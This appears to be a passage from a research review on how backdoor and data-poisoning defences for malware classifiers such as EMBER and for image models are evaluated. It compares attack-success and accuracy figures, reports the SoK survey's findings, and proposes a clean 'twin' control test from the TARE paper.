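Nested Training left 6.8% of triggered malware undetected on EMBER, and the 2024 clustering method left an attack success rate of 7.03% for rare combinations. These two figures come from different samples, attacks and models. PBP's figure is higher, at 15% to 18%, but it comes from a natural-combination trigger that already fooled clean models. Ranking the defences by these figures would mostly reflect differences between the experiments.

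The problem is common in research on backdoor defences. A 2025 review by Abad, Krček and colleagues, *SoK* (not the 2022 paper on explanations with the same short title), covers 183 papers. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small image collections. Clean-label attacks were rare, and only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knew about the defence. Attack success was the most common measure, but fewer than half the papers reported accuracy on clean data, and few reported how long the defence took to run.

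Abad and colleagues also ran nearly 2,800 successful experiments of their own on image models. NAD gave the best overall results on CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, but severely reduced accuracy on the much larger ImageNet. Of the 16 defences, only Metasift worked well on ImageNet, with attack success of at most 1% and accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. Against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100, however, Metasift stopped the backdoor only by reducing accuracy to below 10%. The ranking of the defences therefore depended on the data and the attack. These image experiments can't show which malware defence is best, but they are a good reason not to assume that a ranking from one dataset holds for another.

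Some scores also obscure losses of accuracy that matter for malware detection. Nguyen and colleagues use a defence effectiveness rating that gives equal weight to a percentage point of attack success and a point of clean accuracy. On EMBER at a poison rate of 0.5%, PBP's rating is about 0.895. It would have been 0.907 without any loss of accuracy, a tiny difference for a loss that may correspond to thousands of false alarms.

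Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, propose a control that would help interpret the unexplained gains on EMBER. They run each defence on a poisoned model and on a twin trained the same way but with almost no poison. Because the twin has no working backdoor, any accuracy it loses is due to the defence itself. In tests on image models, one of eight defences ruined the twin, and the other seven lowered its accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points.

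Xu and colleagues also found that some apparent gains came from badly trained starting models. In a widely used benchmark, the training settings for three attacks never reduced the learning rate, the size of the steps a network takes as it learns. The resulting models were less accurate than they should have been, so fine-tuning seemed to both remove the backdoor and improve accuracy. After that one setting was changed, fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the clean twins instead of raising it. Another repair method, fine-pruning, lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it, so a reported accuracy loss is hard to interpret without knowing how much clean data was used.

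*Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, 2026) reports that a repair method worked on several kinds of image network using only 0.1% of the clean data. If that carried over to EMBER, 600 files might be enough, which specialists could realistically check by hand. But several image defences have already failed on malware because file features differ from pixels, so this method would have to be tested on malware first.

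Malware researchers could easily adopt the twin test, because the unpoisoned EMBER data are public. They would run each defence on clean training data or a clean model, then measure the false-positive rate and the detection of triggered malware. Ho and colleagues came closest to this test with their unpoisoned case, and the result changed the meaning of their main figure.
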